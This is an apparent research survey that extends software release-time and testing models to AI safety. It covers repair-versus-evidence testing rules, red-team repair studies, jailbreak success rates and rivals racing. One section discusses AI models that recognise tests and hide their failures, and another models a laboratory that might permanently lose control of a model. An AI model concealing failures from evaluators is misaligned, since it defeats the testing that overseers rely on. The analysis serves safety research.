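A beta test, in which selected customers try the program before release, gives the firm bug reports without much damage to its reputation. August and Niculescu find that when the beta group is larger, a firm whose software has few bugs and whose reports cost little to process tends to extend the test and release later, to make use of the extra testers. If reports are expensive to process, the firm tends to release earlier. These results hold only if detection rates are not too high and existing users do not attract new ones too strongly.

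Their model leaves out the firm's own testing after release, which produces the gains in the two-date model. It therefore shows how user reports affect a firm that relies on its customers to find bugs, and may overstate how much a firm with a permanent test team needs those reports.

### Warranties and successive versions

*Generalized software release and testing stop time policy* (Shrivastava and Sachdeva, 2019) also recommends releasing early and continuing to test when testers' skill changes over time and their fixes add new faults. Saxena and colleagues add a warranty and divide a program's life into four phases: testing, release to first patch, patch to the end of the warranty, and the rest of its life. In their model, a fault costs 3 to fix before release, 6 under warranty and 11 after that, and users find faults at between a fifth and two-fifths of the testers' rate. With a 26-week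 warranty, they find by numerical search that the release should come in week 20.9 and the patch in week 23.1, although their conclusion gives week 20.3 for the release.

The fault counts that Saxena and colleagues report do not match their formulas. They say that testers find 405 faults before release, and that users find 127 in the two weeks before the patch, 24 more under warranty and 13 afterwards. The formulas give about 368, 3, 60 and 92, and these counts reproduce the paper's total cost of about 3,092. Moving the patch from the day of release to the end of the warranty changes that total by less than 1%, because the formulas treat every fault as repaired as soon as someone finds it, so there are none left for the patch to fix.

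The curve behind the example also fits the data poorly. The data, 328 faults in 19 weeks, appear to come from the database application described at the start. Its known faults eventually reached 358, whereas Saxena and colleagues estimate 571.

A developer that plans several versions must decide how long to test each one. *A Study on Optimal Release Schedule for Multiversion Software* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to choose the whole schedule under a fixed budget. Its growth curve allows for a lag between finding a fault and removing it, and for repairs that introduce new faults. The method uses dynamic programming, which breaks a sequence of decisions into stages and accounts for how each decision affects later ones. In numerical tests, a schedule updated with new information did better than one that set the release dates one at a time.

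Huang and colleagues warn that overestimating the parameters of the growth curve can cut testing dangerously short. In the original running example, with no delay cost, a team that thinks the detection rate b is 0.1 when it is really 0.05 would release in week 30 instead of week 46. It would expect five faults to remain, but there would be 22.

### When early release stops paying

The savings in the two-date model depend on users installing patches. If half the users never install them, a fault that testers find after release still does half its usual damage. The best release date then moves from week 9.4 to week 16, and the saving over the one-date policy falls from 163 to 25. If patches prevent less than about a quarter of the damage, testing after release costs more than it saves, so the best policy is to stop testing at release.

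The developer also has to find faults before users have suffered most of the harm. The share of faults that users find first, u/(b + u), is 29% in the example. With a much larger user base, u might be 5 a week, and users would find 99% of the faults first. The best release date is then week 18.4, almost the same as when release and the end of testing must share a date, and testing ends about two days later. Slow repairs add to the harm from heavy use. If a patch takes two weeks, each fault that users report causes on average ten more failures before the patch is ready when u is 5, but only 0.04 when u is 0.02.

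Finally, the models give every field failure the same limited cost. But *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* describes a situation in which each possible failure is unlikely, the chance that at least one will occur is not small, and nobody can predict how severe the next one will be. Some failures also cannot be undone. Leaked medical records remain exposed even after a patch closes the hole they leaked through.

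Suppose there is a probability π that the program contains one fault whose first failure causes an irreversible loss K. Testers and users find it at the usual rates, b and u. If the developer releases at T and then tests for ever, the probability that users trigger the fault before testers find it is exp(−bT)·u/(b + u). The expected loss is therefore at least

πK·exp(−bT)·u/(b + u).

Testing after release can reduce the expected loss to, at best, u/(b + u) of what it would otherwise be, which is 2/7 here. An extra ln(3.5)/b, or 25 weeks, of testing before release would achieve the same reduction. For reducing this risk, the ability to patch can therefore replace at most 25 weeks of testing before release, however large K is. But each tenfold increase in K requires another 46 weeks of testing before release to keep the expected loss the same.

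If π is 1% and K is $1 billion, the earlier plan of releasing in week 9.4 and testing until week 36 has an expected loss of about $2.5 million from this one fault, more than four times the plan's other costs combined. Even testing indefinitely after that release would leave an expected loss of $1.8 million. The best plan is now to release in week 34 and test until week 77, at a total expected cost of about $1.6 million. Patching still saves money compared with ending testing at release, but it no longer justifies releasing in the third month.

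This calculation assumes that the developer would pay the whole $1 billion. A company worth $50 million can lose no more than that, so the cheapest release date for the company is between weeks 12 and 13, and other people bear the rest of the risk. The monopolist in Arora and colleagues' model releases later than is best for society, but a developer that can cause more harm than it can pay for may release much too early.

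## Writing AI safety testing into a release-time model

AI developers often face the situation just described, in which a single failure could do harm that no patch can reverse and that the developer would only partly pay for. A release-time model can represent this by replacing the cost of each fault with the expected harm from one serious failure. The right formula then depends on what testing achieves. Testing lowers the failure hazard if testers find ways to make an AI model misbehave and the developer trains the behaviour away, but not if the developer only learns how dangerous the AI model is. These two assumptions can lead to very different release dates. The release formulas derived from them here extend the software models and do not come from a published study.

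### When testing makes the model safer

Suppose that testing and repair together remove a constant proportion of the reachable hazard each week. After T weeks, the hazard in use is

h(T) = h0·exp(−bT) + h_min.

The part that testing can reduce starts at h0 and shrinks at the rate b. The constant h_min covers failures that the tests never trigger or that retraining does not fix.

Let D be the harm from a serious failure, s the share of it that the developer bears, and L the number of weeks the AI model stays in use, now counted from release. For small risks, the probability of a failure during the deployment is about L·h(T), so the developer's expected cost is

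wT + sDL·[h0·exp(−bT) + h_min].

Another week of testing costs w and lowers the expected loss by sDLb·h0·exp(−bT). Setting the two equal gives the *repair rule*:

T* = (1/b)·ln(s·D·L·b·h0/w).

It has the same form as the Okumoto–Goel rule, with sDL·h0 in place of a(c2 − c1). It omits the cost of the testers, but replacing w with c3 + w would include it.

Suppose h0 is 0.001 per week, L is 100 weeks, b is 0.1 per week and w is 20, with money again in thousands of dollars. A serious failure does $100 million of harm, so D is 100,000. Without testing, the chance of such a failure during the deployment is about 10%. A developer that bears all the harm tests for 39 weeks, and one that bears a tenth of it tests for 16. Doubling w shortens testing by seven weeks in both cases.

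| Share of harm borne, s | Best release T* (weeks) | Chance of a failure that testing could have prevented | Developer's expected cost | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.1 | 0.2% | 982 | 982 |
| 50% | 32.2 | 0.4% | 844 | 1,044 |
| 10% | 16.1 | 2% | 522 | 2,322 |
| 2% | 0 | 10% | 200 | 10,000 |

The developer that bears a tenth of the harm lowers its own cost by 280 when it releases in week 16 instead of week 39, but raises the total cost by 1,340. Making it bear half the harm would remove most of that increase.

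The reachable hazard left at the best release date, w/(sDLb), does not depend on h0, just as the number of residual faults did not depend on a, so an AI model that starts out ten times as dangerous gets 23 more weeks of testing.

The floor h_min does not affect the release date either, because testing cannot change it, but it does affect whether to release at all. If an immediate release would earn a profit V of 5,000, a developer that bears all the harm should cancel the release when the floor implies more than about a 4% chance of a serious failure during the deployment. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would still release even if that chance were nearly one half.

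### When testing only informs the developer

Now suppose that testing leaves the AI model unchanged. The developer does not know the hazard but describes its beliefs with a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/β, as if the developer had already seen α failures in β weeks of use. After t further units of testing without a failure, the mean is

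α/(β + t).

With α = 1 and β = 1,000 weeks, the mean starts at 0.001 a week, the same as h0 above. Testing equivalent to 1,000 failure-free weeks halves the mean.

Such a test does not make the AI model safer. It could also have produced a failure, which would have raised the mean, and the mean averaged over all possible results is still 0.001. Testing therefore has value only if a bad result could persuade the developer not to release.

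To put a date on this, suppose that one week of testing provides as much evidence as k = 100 weeks of use, because testers concentrate on dangerous requests. The developer tests for T weeks, releases if it sees no serious failure and cancels if it sees one. With α = 1, the chance of a clean test is β/(β + kT), so the expected profit is

[β/(β + kT)]·[V − wT − sDL/(β + kT)].

The best length of testing, which can be called the *evidence rule*, is

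T* = 2sDL/(kV + wβ) − β/k.

If this is negative, testing is not worthwhile, and the developer releases at once if V exceeds the expected harm and cancels otherwise. It also cancels if the expected profit at T* is negative.

In the example, a developer that bears all the harm would lose money by releasing at once, because the expected harm of 10,000 is twice the profit. Its best plan is to test for 28 weeks, which gives a 26% chance of a clean result. A clean result cuts the expected harm to 2,600 and makes release worthwhile. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm expects to pay only 1,000, so it releases without testing.

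| Case | Repair rule | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all the harm | week 39 | week 28 if clean |
| Developer bears a tenth | week 16 | release at once |
| All the harm, delay cost doubled | week 32 | week 27 if clean |
| All the harm, profit V doubled | week 39 | week 10 if clean |
| All the harm, D doubled | week 46 | week 67 if clean |
| All the harm, D ten times as large | week 62 | cancel without testing |

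Under the repair rule, the time before release grows with the logarithm of the harm, because each week of repair removes a fixed proportion of the hazard. Under the evidence rule, the expected hazard falls only in proportion to 1/(β + t), so twice the harm requires more than twice the testing. Beyond a certain level of harm, the profit is gone before the evidence is good enough to justify release. The same happens if testing is too uninformative, and a developer that bears all the harm does best to cancel at the start if a week of testing provides less evidence than about 23 weeks of use.

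A real developer would not always cancel after one failure. It might test for longer or repair the AI model, but after a repair the count of clean tests should start again, as it should for ordinary software. A developer that makes repairs therefore needs the repair rule to decide how long to keep improving the model and the evidence rule to decide how long to test the final version.

The evidence rule depends heavily on the prior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) assumes that the rate of harmful answers is either an unacceptable p or an acceptable fraction of p, which is half in the main example. Suppose the two rates start out equally likely, and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, clean results must then cut the odds of the unacceptable rate by a factor of 100. That takes 915 test prompts if p is 1 in 100, and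 92,097 if p is 1 in 10,000.

In Kaur's formula, the number of prompts grows with the logarithm of the cost ratio, as in the repair rule, because there are only two possible rates and each clean result shrinks the odds of the higher one by a constant factor. The gamma prior allows every rate in between, so the mean rate falls more slowly. The amount of testing that a catastrophic harm justifies therefore depends partly on the choice of prior, which a run of clean tests cannot settle.

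*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a stopping rule based on an upper confidence bound on the chance that the next input will cause a failure nobody has seen before. Testing stops once the bound drops below a threshold. The bound holds at every step simultaneously, so the developer can check it after each test without being misled by a lucky run of tests with no new failures. The simplest version requires test inputs drawn independently from a single distribution, and the developer still has to choose the threshold.

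### Evidence that repair lowers failure rates

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, then repaired it and tested it again. A second language model wrote the attacks by combining a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and it returned more often to combinations that had worked. The search ran for nine hours on eight processors, produced 4,000 samples and found weaknesses at a rate of 63.5%. Repair took another four hours. It began with the reward model, which scores answers during training, because a reward model that gives high scores to harmful answers would train the language model to produce them. In the next round of testing, the rate fell to 4.3%.

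With b = 0.1 a week and no floor, a fall of that size would take 27 weeks. Here it took 13 hours, so b depends on how far the developer has automated the work. Two measurements are too few to tell whether the remaining 4.3% would also have disappeared or was already close to the floor. Liang and colleagues think much of it would be hard to remove, because the remaining failures often involve ambiguous requests. When they left out the training data that discourages needless refusals, the share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 97% to 99%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 19%.

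The fall from 63.5% to 4.3% may also overstate the improvement. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if both are valid measurements of comparable quantities. The search in ARES adapts to the model it attacks, so the two rounds may have used different mixtures of attacks. Unsafe answers fell by a factor of 15 in the project's own tests, but by factors of five (from 25% to 5%) and seven (from 21% to 3%) on two standard benchmarks.

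Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, repeated the cycle on four larger models. In each round they collected successful attacks, tried several ways of training against them and kept the safest result that still followed instructions and answered harmless requests. The process stopped after one to three successful rounds, when no further update passed these checks. The results varied with the type of attack:

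| Attack benchmark | Used in training? | Average success before | Average success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | same source of requests | 33% | 1% |
| H-CoT | no | 88% | 7% |
| X-Teaming | no | 86% | 31% |

X-Teaming adapts its attack over several turns of conversation. A developer that estimated h_min from WildJailbreak alone would greatly underestimate it for users who attack in this way. The floor also depends on the test pool as well as the AI model. Adding X-Teaming to the pool would probably make some of those failures repairable, and so move part of h_min into h0.

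Both projects measured failures that occur in at least a few of every thousand attacks. The hazard in the release formula concerns much rarer and much more harmful events, and neither project shows that repair reduces those at the same rate.

### Evidence from tests that only measure

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four language models repeatedly on the same 90 safety-related prompts, without fixing any failures. With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. Every model failed on more of the prompts when tested with up to 100 answers per prompt. Estimates of the failure rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 answers.

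Broadwater then multiplied the failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict failures in use. For 100,000 queries like the test prompts, the model Gemma 3N would give about 5,400 harmful answers and GPT-OSS-20B about 1,300. If failures to refuse and incoherent answers also count, the figures are about 19,500 and 7,800. The hazard in a release formula therefore depends on how failure is defined and on what users ask. Ordinary users rarely send prompts like the ones in the test.

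A test that produces no failures can still help predict them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour if asked again. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and use it to predict how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

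They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% of the forecasts underestimated the probability, which is the dangerous kind of error. A tenfold error in h0 moves the release date by 23 weeks under the repair rule, so these forecasts are useful but not precise. They also depend on future queries resembling the test queries and on attackers not adapting.

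A developer that uses only the count of failures faces the limits of failure-free testing described earlier. Kaur calculates the chance that a harmful model passes a test without one harmful answer:

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
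| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Suites of this size can provide good evidence about common harms but almost none about harms that occur once in 100,000 answers. The evidence is weaker still if the prompts aren't independent. If a benchmark contains 25 variations on each template and results within a template have a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

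Skilled attackers can provide evidence faster. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A campaign that finds nothing is then as informative as roughly 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But a campaign counts as one trial even if it contains 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the previous answers. Developers also need to know how often the campaign would succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost none report this.

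### Where AI models differ from ordinary programs

Reliability-growth models count faults that programmers can fix one at a time. A language model's harmful answer doesn't come from a particular line of code, and the model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that testers can test only a tiny part of what an AI model might do, so any claim about the rest depends on an unknown distribution of errors. Repeated rounds of red-teaming and retraining do not remove this problem.

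The last objection also applies to ordinary software; Spelda and Stritecky take it from a critique of software testing. The repair rule requires only that the hazard fall by a steady proportion, not that the faults be separate. The ReSI results even suggest that AI models have an advantage, since training them against some attacks also protected them against others.

The steady proportion is a stronger assumption. If the reachable hazard comes from many kinds of failure, whose detection rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1 a week, it falls as h0/(1 + bT), much more slowly than it would at a steady proportion. The best release date becomes week 61 for a developer that bears all the harm and week 12 for one that bears a tenth. The gap between them grows from 23 weeks to 48, so the best date depends even more on the share of the harm that the developer bears.

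Repairs can also do damage. Ministral, one of the four models in ReSI, fell from 71% to 66% on a reasoning benchmark that the checks on each update did not include. Repairs also don't always last. Spelda and Stritecky cite work in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid a model's safety training, so the floor is higher for models that users can retrain.

Repairs to ordinary programs can also cause new failures, and the same correction works. If new failures cancel a tenth of each repair's benefit, the effective b is 0.09 and the best release moves from week 39 to week 42. Checks on each update can limit the side effects. Two of the models in ReSI answered more harmless requests after repair than before. Lost usefulness has to be modelled separately, because it lowers V instead of raising the hazard.

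A more serious difference is the presence of attackers, because software reliability estimates assume that users aren't trying to cause failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) on this basis distinguishes reliability from security, which requires analyzing a malicious actor. An attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt had a 4.3% chance of success, the rate in the second ARES round, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed with probability 89%. Cutting the rate from 63.5% to 4.3% would therefore give little protection against an attacker who can try that many times.

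It would help much more if the developer limited the number of attempts. An attacker whose account closes after five attempts would succeed only 20% of the time, compared with 99% before the repair. The hazard can therefore still describe attacks if it combines how often people attack, how many attempts they get and how often an attempt succeeds. Testing before release lowers only the success rate per attempt, and nobody knows in advance how often people will attack.

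An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Retraining might then teach the model to behave well only in tests, which would lower the measured hazard but not the hazard in use.

Even a modest suspicion of this kind can undermine a clean result. Suppose the developer in the evidence example assigns a 10% probability to the AI model hiding its failures during tests and having a hazard of 0.001 a week in use. An honest model has only a 26% chance of passing 28 weeks of testing, but a model that hides its failures always passes. After a clean test, the probability that the model is hiding failures is therefore 30%, and further clean tests raise it. At 30%, the expected harm is about 4,800 instead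 of 2,600, and release is no longer worthwhile.

Better tests can partly solve this problem. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or running small trials with real users, which should give an AI model fewer clues that it is being tested. They also propose using their forecasts to monitor a model after release. Kaur recommends a check on a model known to be unsafe, but this helps less here because that model may not hide its behaviour as the tested model does.

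The formulas also assume that the hazard stays constant after release, but an AI model may gain users every week. If use grows by 2% a week, 100 weeks of deployment bring as much use as 319 weeks at the initial level. Replacing L with 319 moves the best release from week 39 to week 51. If greater capability mainly increases the harm from a failure, it can be modelled by raising D, and a tenfold increase adds 23 weeks. New abilities that create new kinds of failure are harder to allow for, because the old tests may not cover them.

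Frequent new versions cause a different problem. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety training for one version does not necessarily carry over to the next. If a version stays in use for only 13 weeks, a developer that bears all the harm tests it for 19 weeks instead of 39, because there is less time for a failure to occur. But if every version is tested for only 19 weeks, the chance of a preventable failure over 100 weeks rises from 0.2% to 1.5%. The developer can avoid much of the extra testing by reusing what it has learned, which some later models represent as a stock of safety knowledge. If old tests and training data remove three-quarters of a new version's initial hazard, five weeks of testing reduce the hazard to the level that would otherwise take 19 weeks to reach.

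Finally, testing itself can do harm. An ordinary program on a test machine seldom affects anyone else, but AI agents under test have reached outside systems, as in several incidents in 2026. Let ρ be the risk of a serious failure in a week of testing, relative to a week of use at the same hazard. The repair rule becomes

T* = (1/b)·ln[sD·h0·(Lb − ρ)/w].

In the example, Lb is 10. If a week of testing is as dangerous as a week of use, the best release comes one week earlier, in week 38. If testing is five times as dangerous, it comes in week 32. Testing is therefore still largely justified unless it is nearly ten times as dangerous as use. It could be that dangerous if testers switch off safeguards or give an agent more freedom than any user would have. Releasing sooner would then lower the expected harm, but only by shortening dangerous tests, and isolating the tests more securely would usually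 be better. Cancelling the release protects less in this case, because it cannot undo harm that the tests have already caused.

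## Models of when to release or slow AI, 2025 and 2026

The repair rule assumes that the AI model's capabilities stay the same during the wait and that each week of delay causes the same loss. Several researchers dropped one or both of these assumptions in 2025 and 2026. In their models, AI may become more capable while its developer works on safety, attackers may get a new AI model on the same day as everyone else, or a rival may respond by speeding up or slowing down.

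### Hazard that grows with capability

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a laboratory that builds ever stronger AI models and might permanently lose control of one. Gan works out when a regulator can guarantee both that the failure hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will come more than a set number of months late.

The laboratory divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, making its AI models more capable, and safety research. Capability, F, runs from 0 for an AI that fully automates software engineering to 1 for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later AI model. The failure hazard per month is

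[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·exp(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the *state hazard*, which comes from running an AI model of capability F and adds up while that model is in use. The second, k(F)·dF/dt, is the *step hazard*, which comes from advancing to a stronger AI model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and is proportional to the speed of progress, dF/dt. A laboratory that takes twice as long to make the same advance has half the step hazard each month for twice as many months. Without safety research, slowing down therefore leaves the total step hazard unchanged and raises the total state hazard.

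If capability stays constant and knowledge grows at a constant rate b, then S is bT and the hazard is h·exp(−bT). In the repair rule, this is the part of the hazard that testing can reduce. Gan lets h rise as the AI becomes more capable. Gan also leaves out the floor h_min, so enough safety research can reduce the hazard to any level.

### The shortest possible wait

The strongest AI model in the series must also stay under the ceiling. The step hazard cannot be negative, so the state hazard alone has to meet the condition

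h(1)·exp(−S) ≤ ceiling.

Taking logarithms gives the knowledge that the laboratory needs by the end, S ≥ ln[h(1)/ceiling]. Dividing by the fastest rate at which it can learn gives the minimum time:

ln[h(1)/ceiling]/(fastest learning rate).

In Gan's scenario, h(1) is 2.82 a month and the ceiling is 0.0492, so safety knowledge has to cut the hazard 57-fold. The logarithm of that ratio is 4.05. Safety research normally gets 5% of the compute and adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes 8.3% of the hazard. With all the compute, it adds 0.236 a month. That is only 2.74 times as much learning from 20 times the compute, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of dedicated compute. Even with all the compute, the 57-fold cut therefore takes at least 17.2 months (4.05 / 0.236).

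At full speed, development would take 18 months, and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, so 30 months are available. The minimum time needed is 17.2 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, and it rises in inverse proportion as productivity falls. It reaches 30 months when productivity is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value, and below that level no plan can meet both promises.

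Yamada and Osaki's earliest acceptable release date is also the logarithm of the reduction needed divided by the rate of improvement. In both formulas, tightening the requirement by a given factor adds a fixed amount of time, here 2.9 months for each halving of the ceiling. Neither formula includes the losses from delay.

A regulator could instead fix how the laboratory divides its compute. Development dates are then certain, but weak safety research leads to higher risk. One such rule in Gan's scenario limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and gives 25% to safety. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points compared with full speed, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous AI models. Under a ceiling, weak safety research causes delay instead. A laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the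 ceiling finishes up to 12 months late if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months late if it is half as productive and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive.

### Learn first, then catch up

The 17.2-month minimum is optimistic because it ignores the step hazard and leaves no compute for building stronger AI models. Gan therefore also gives a plan that works, *learn-then-replay*. For 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research, and capability does not increase. The laboratory then follows the full-speed development path exactly one year late.

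The plan relies on compute, which doubles every six months in the scenario. At first, full-speed development uses half of the laboratory's compute. A year later the laboratory has four times as much, so the same work takes an eighth of it and the other seven-eighths can go to safety research.

At the end of the full-speed path, the step hazard equals the state hazard, so the total hazard before any safety knowledge is about 115 times the ceiling. The laboratory therefore needs safety knowledge, S, of 4.74 instead of 4.05. It can reach this if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the first year contributes 1.96 and the 18 months of development contribute 2.78. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, it is unclear from Gan's results whether some other plan would work.

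At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, against 75% for full-speed development at the assumed productivity. Full speed would be even riskier at 0.69, so the plan reduces risk by more than the 67 percentage points between these figures. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, so they lose all the value of services over two years and 13% over five years. The five-year loss is no larger because compute and quality grow so quickly that most of the value comes near the end.

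A regulator that can rule out safety research being less productive than assumed can promise the same ceiling and deadline with a smaller loss of services. The laboratory then learns for 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1% of five-year services. At the assumed productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 2% under the stricter plan, because the plan with the smaller loss has no safety margin. Better evidence about safety research can therefore reduce the services customers lose without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

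The learn-then-replay plan also depends on early knowledge protecting much stronger AI models later. It needs productivity 21% above the theoretical minimum if all of that knowledge transfers, and 2.2 times the minimum if half of it loses its value as capability rises.

### Where the scenario's numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgments:

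- full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe;
- a system of independent safety assessment lowers that probability to about 40%;
- a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan estimates the productivity of safety research by treating independent assessment as a 12-month pause and choosing the productivity at which that pause lowers the risk to 40%. If assessment lowered the risk only to 50%, the estimate would be about 30% lower.

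The 75% figure is also disputed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, and shows that a lower figure would not change the bounds of 0.57 and 0.69, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion to the hazard. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the final hazard would need only a 12-fold cut, and the minimum time would be 10.5 months instead of 17.2.

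The rival affects the model only through the 12-month deadline. It does not speed up, slow down or release anything unsafe, and the laboratory is assumed to obey the regulator. The ceiling is a weak guarantee, because a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% probability of catastrophe. The low risks in the scenario come from plans that stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

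### Early access for defenders

For some AI models, the main danger is that attackers will use them. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study an AI model that can find software security flaws, which helps both defenders who repair them and attackers who exploit them. The developer can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it, or give it only to defenders for W weeks before general release.

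Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, and users then install it gradually over nine weeks. Attackers need only find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, they can also study it to find the flaw. Each side attempts one action a week, and the AI model it uses determines the chance of success. Attackers with a working exploit do one unit of damage a week, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch.

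The developer chooses W to maximise

(defenders' welfare) − (delay cost per week) × W.

The delay cost plays the same part as w in the release-time rule. The best early-access window ends when another week would give defenders protection worth less than the delay costs the developer. The wait lets defenders repair other people's software before attackers have the same tool, but it does not make the AI model itself safer.

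Weekly success rates cannot be observed directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them for five AI models from benchmark results and the developers' own documentation. GPT-5.1 made a separate set of estimates in each of five roles, including malware analyst and compliance officer. The estimated chance of writing a working exploit in a given week rose from 14% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 26% for its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%.

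The average wait for a success is one divided by its weekly chance, so adding up the steps gives an average time for each side to deal with a single flaw:

| AI models in use | Attackers have an exploit (weeks) | Defenders send out a patch (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides use Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only defenders use Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

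A general release speeds up both sides but doubles the attackers' lead, from about one and a half weeks to three. Early access puts defenders ahead by about one and a half weeks. In the full calculation, giving both sides Mythos Preview instead of GPT-4o, a much older AI model, raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes defenders' welfare.

With two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 a week, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days. It raises defenders' welfare by 3.48 compared with general release and costs the developer 1.2. If the delay cost were more than about 0.145 a week, a 24-round window would be worse than general release, although a shorter one could still be better.

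Landolt and colleagues tested the result with a single flaw, drawing new success rates at random around the panel's averages 150 times for each new AI model. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. For Mythos Preview it was best in 95%, with a median window of 12 weeks. The recommendation of early access is therefore much firmer than the 168-day window, which halves with one flaw instead of two.

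The runs probably understate the uncertainty, because they estimate it from disagreement among five versions of the same language model, which may share errors. The delay cost is not based on data either. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.05 from the part of the range where the length of the window is a real decision.

The paper compares the result with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. One partner, Mozilla, reportedly found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the AI model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This supports the idea that early access helps defenders, but it does not test the 168-day figure, because Landolt and colleagues do not compare that figure with the programme's actual length. Their model also has at most three flaws and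 no rival developer. If a competitor released an equally capable AI model in week 5, attackers could use that one, and the remaining 19 weeks would give no protection.

### Rivals who can slow down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed of AI development from 0 to 1. Safety research outside the firms advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Firms that are level with safety research can keep developing AI without this risk by slowing to speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call *pacing*.

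Each firm's profit grows at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race (speed 1) and at g(α − β) if both pace (speed g). Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α, which is more than it loses when both slow down, because the rival's progress continues to reduce its profit. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, slowing down costs 0.5 if the rival slows too and 1 if it does not. The delay cost therefore depends on what the rival does, whereas the release-time rule uses a fixed delay cost w.

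Let λ be the disaster hazard once the leading firm is ahead of safety research, assumed constant for simplicity. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety research cannot keep pacing for ever, because either would gain by racing.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is. A firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

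In the second case, both firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two evenly matched firms each get 0.400 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm gains nothing by slowing down alone, so both may continue to race. Each firm prefers to pace if the other does, so they need only enough confidence in each other, whereas Wang and colleagues' software vendors face a prisoner's dilemma.

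Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less growth by staying level with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so even a small hazard is enough to make pacing worthwhile.

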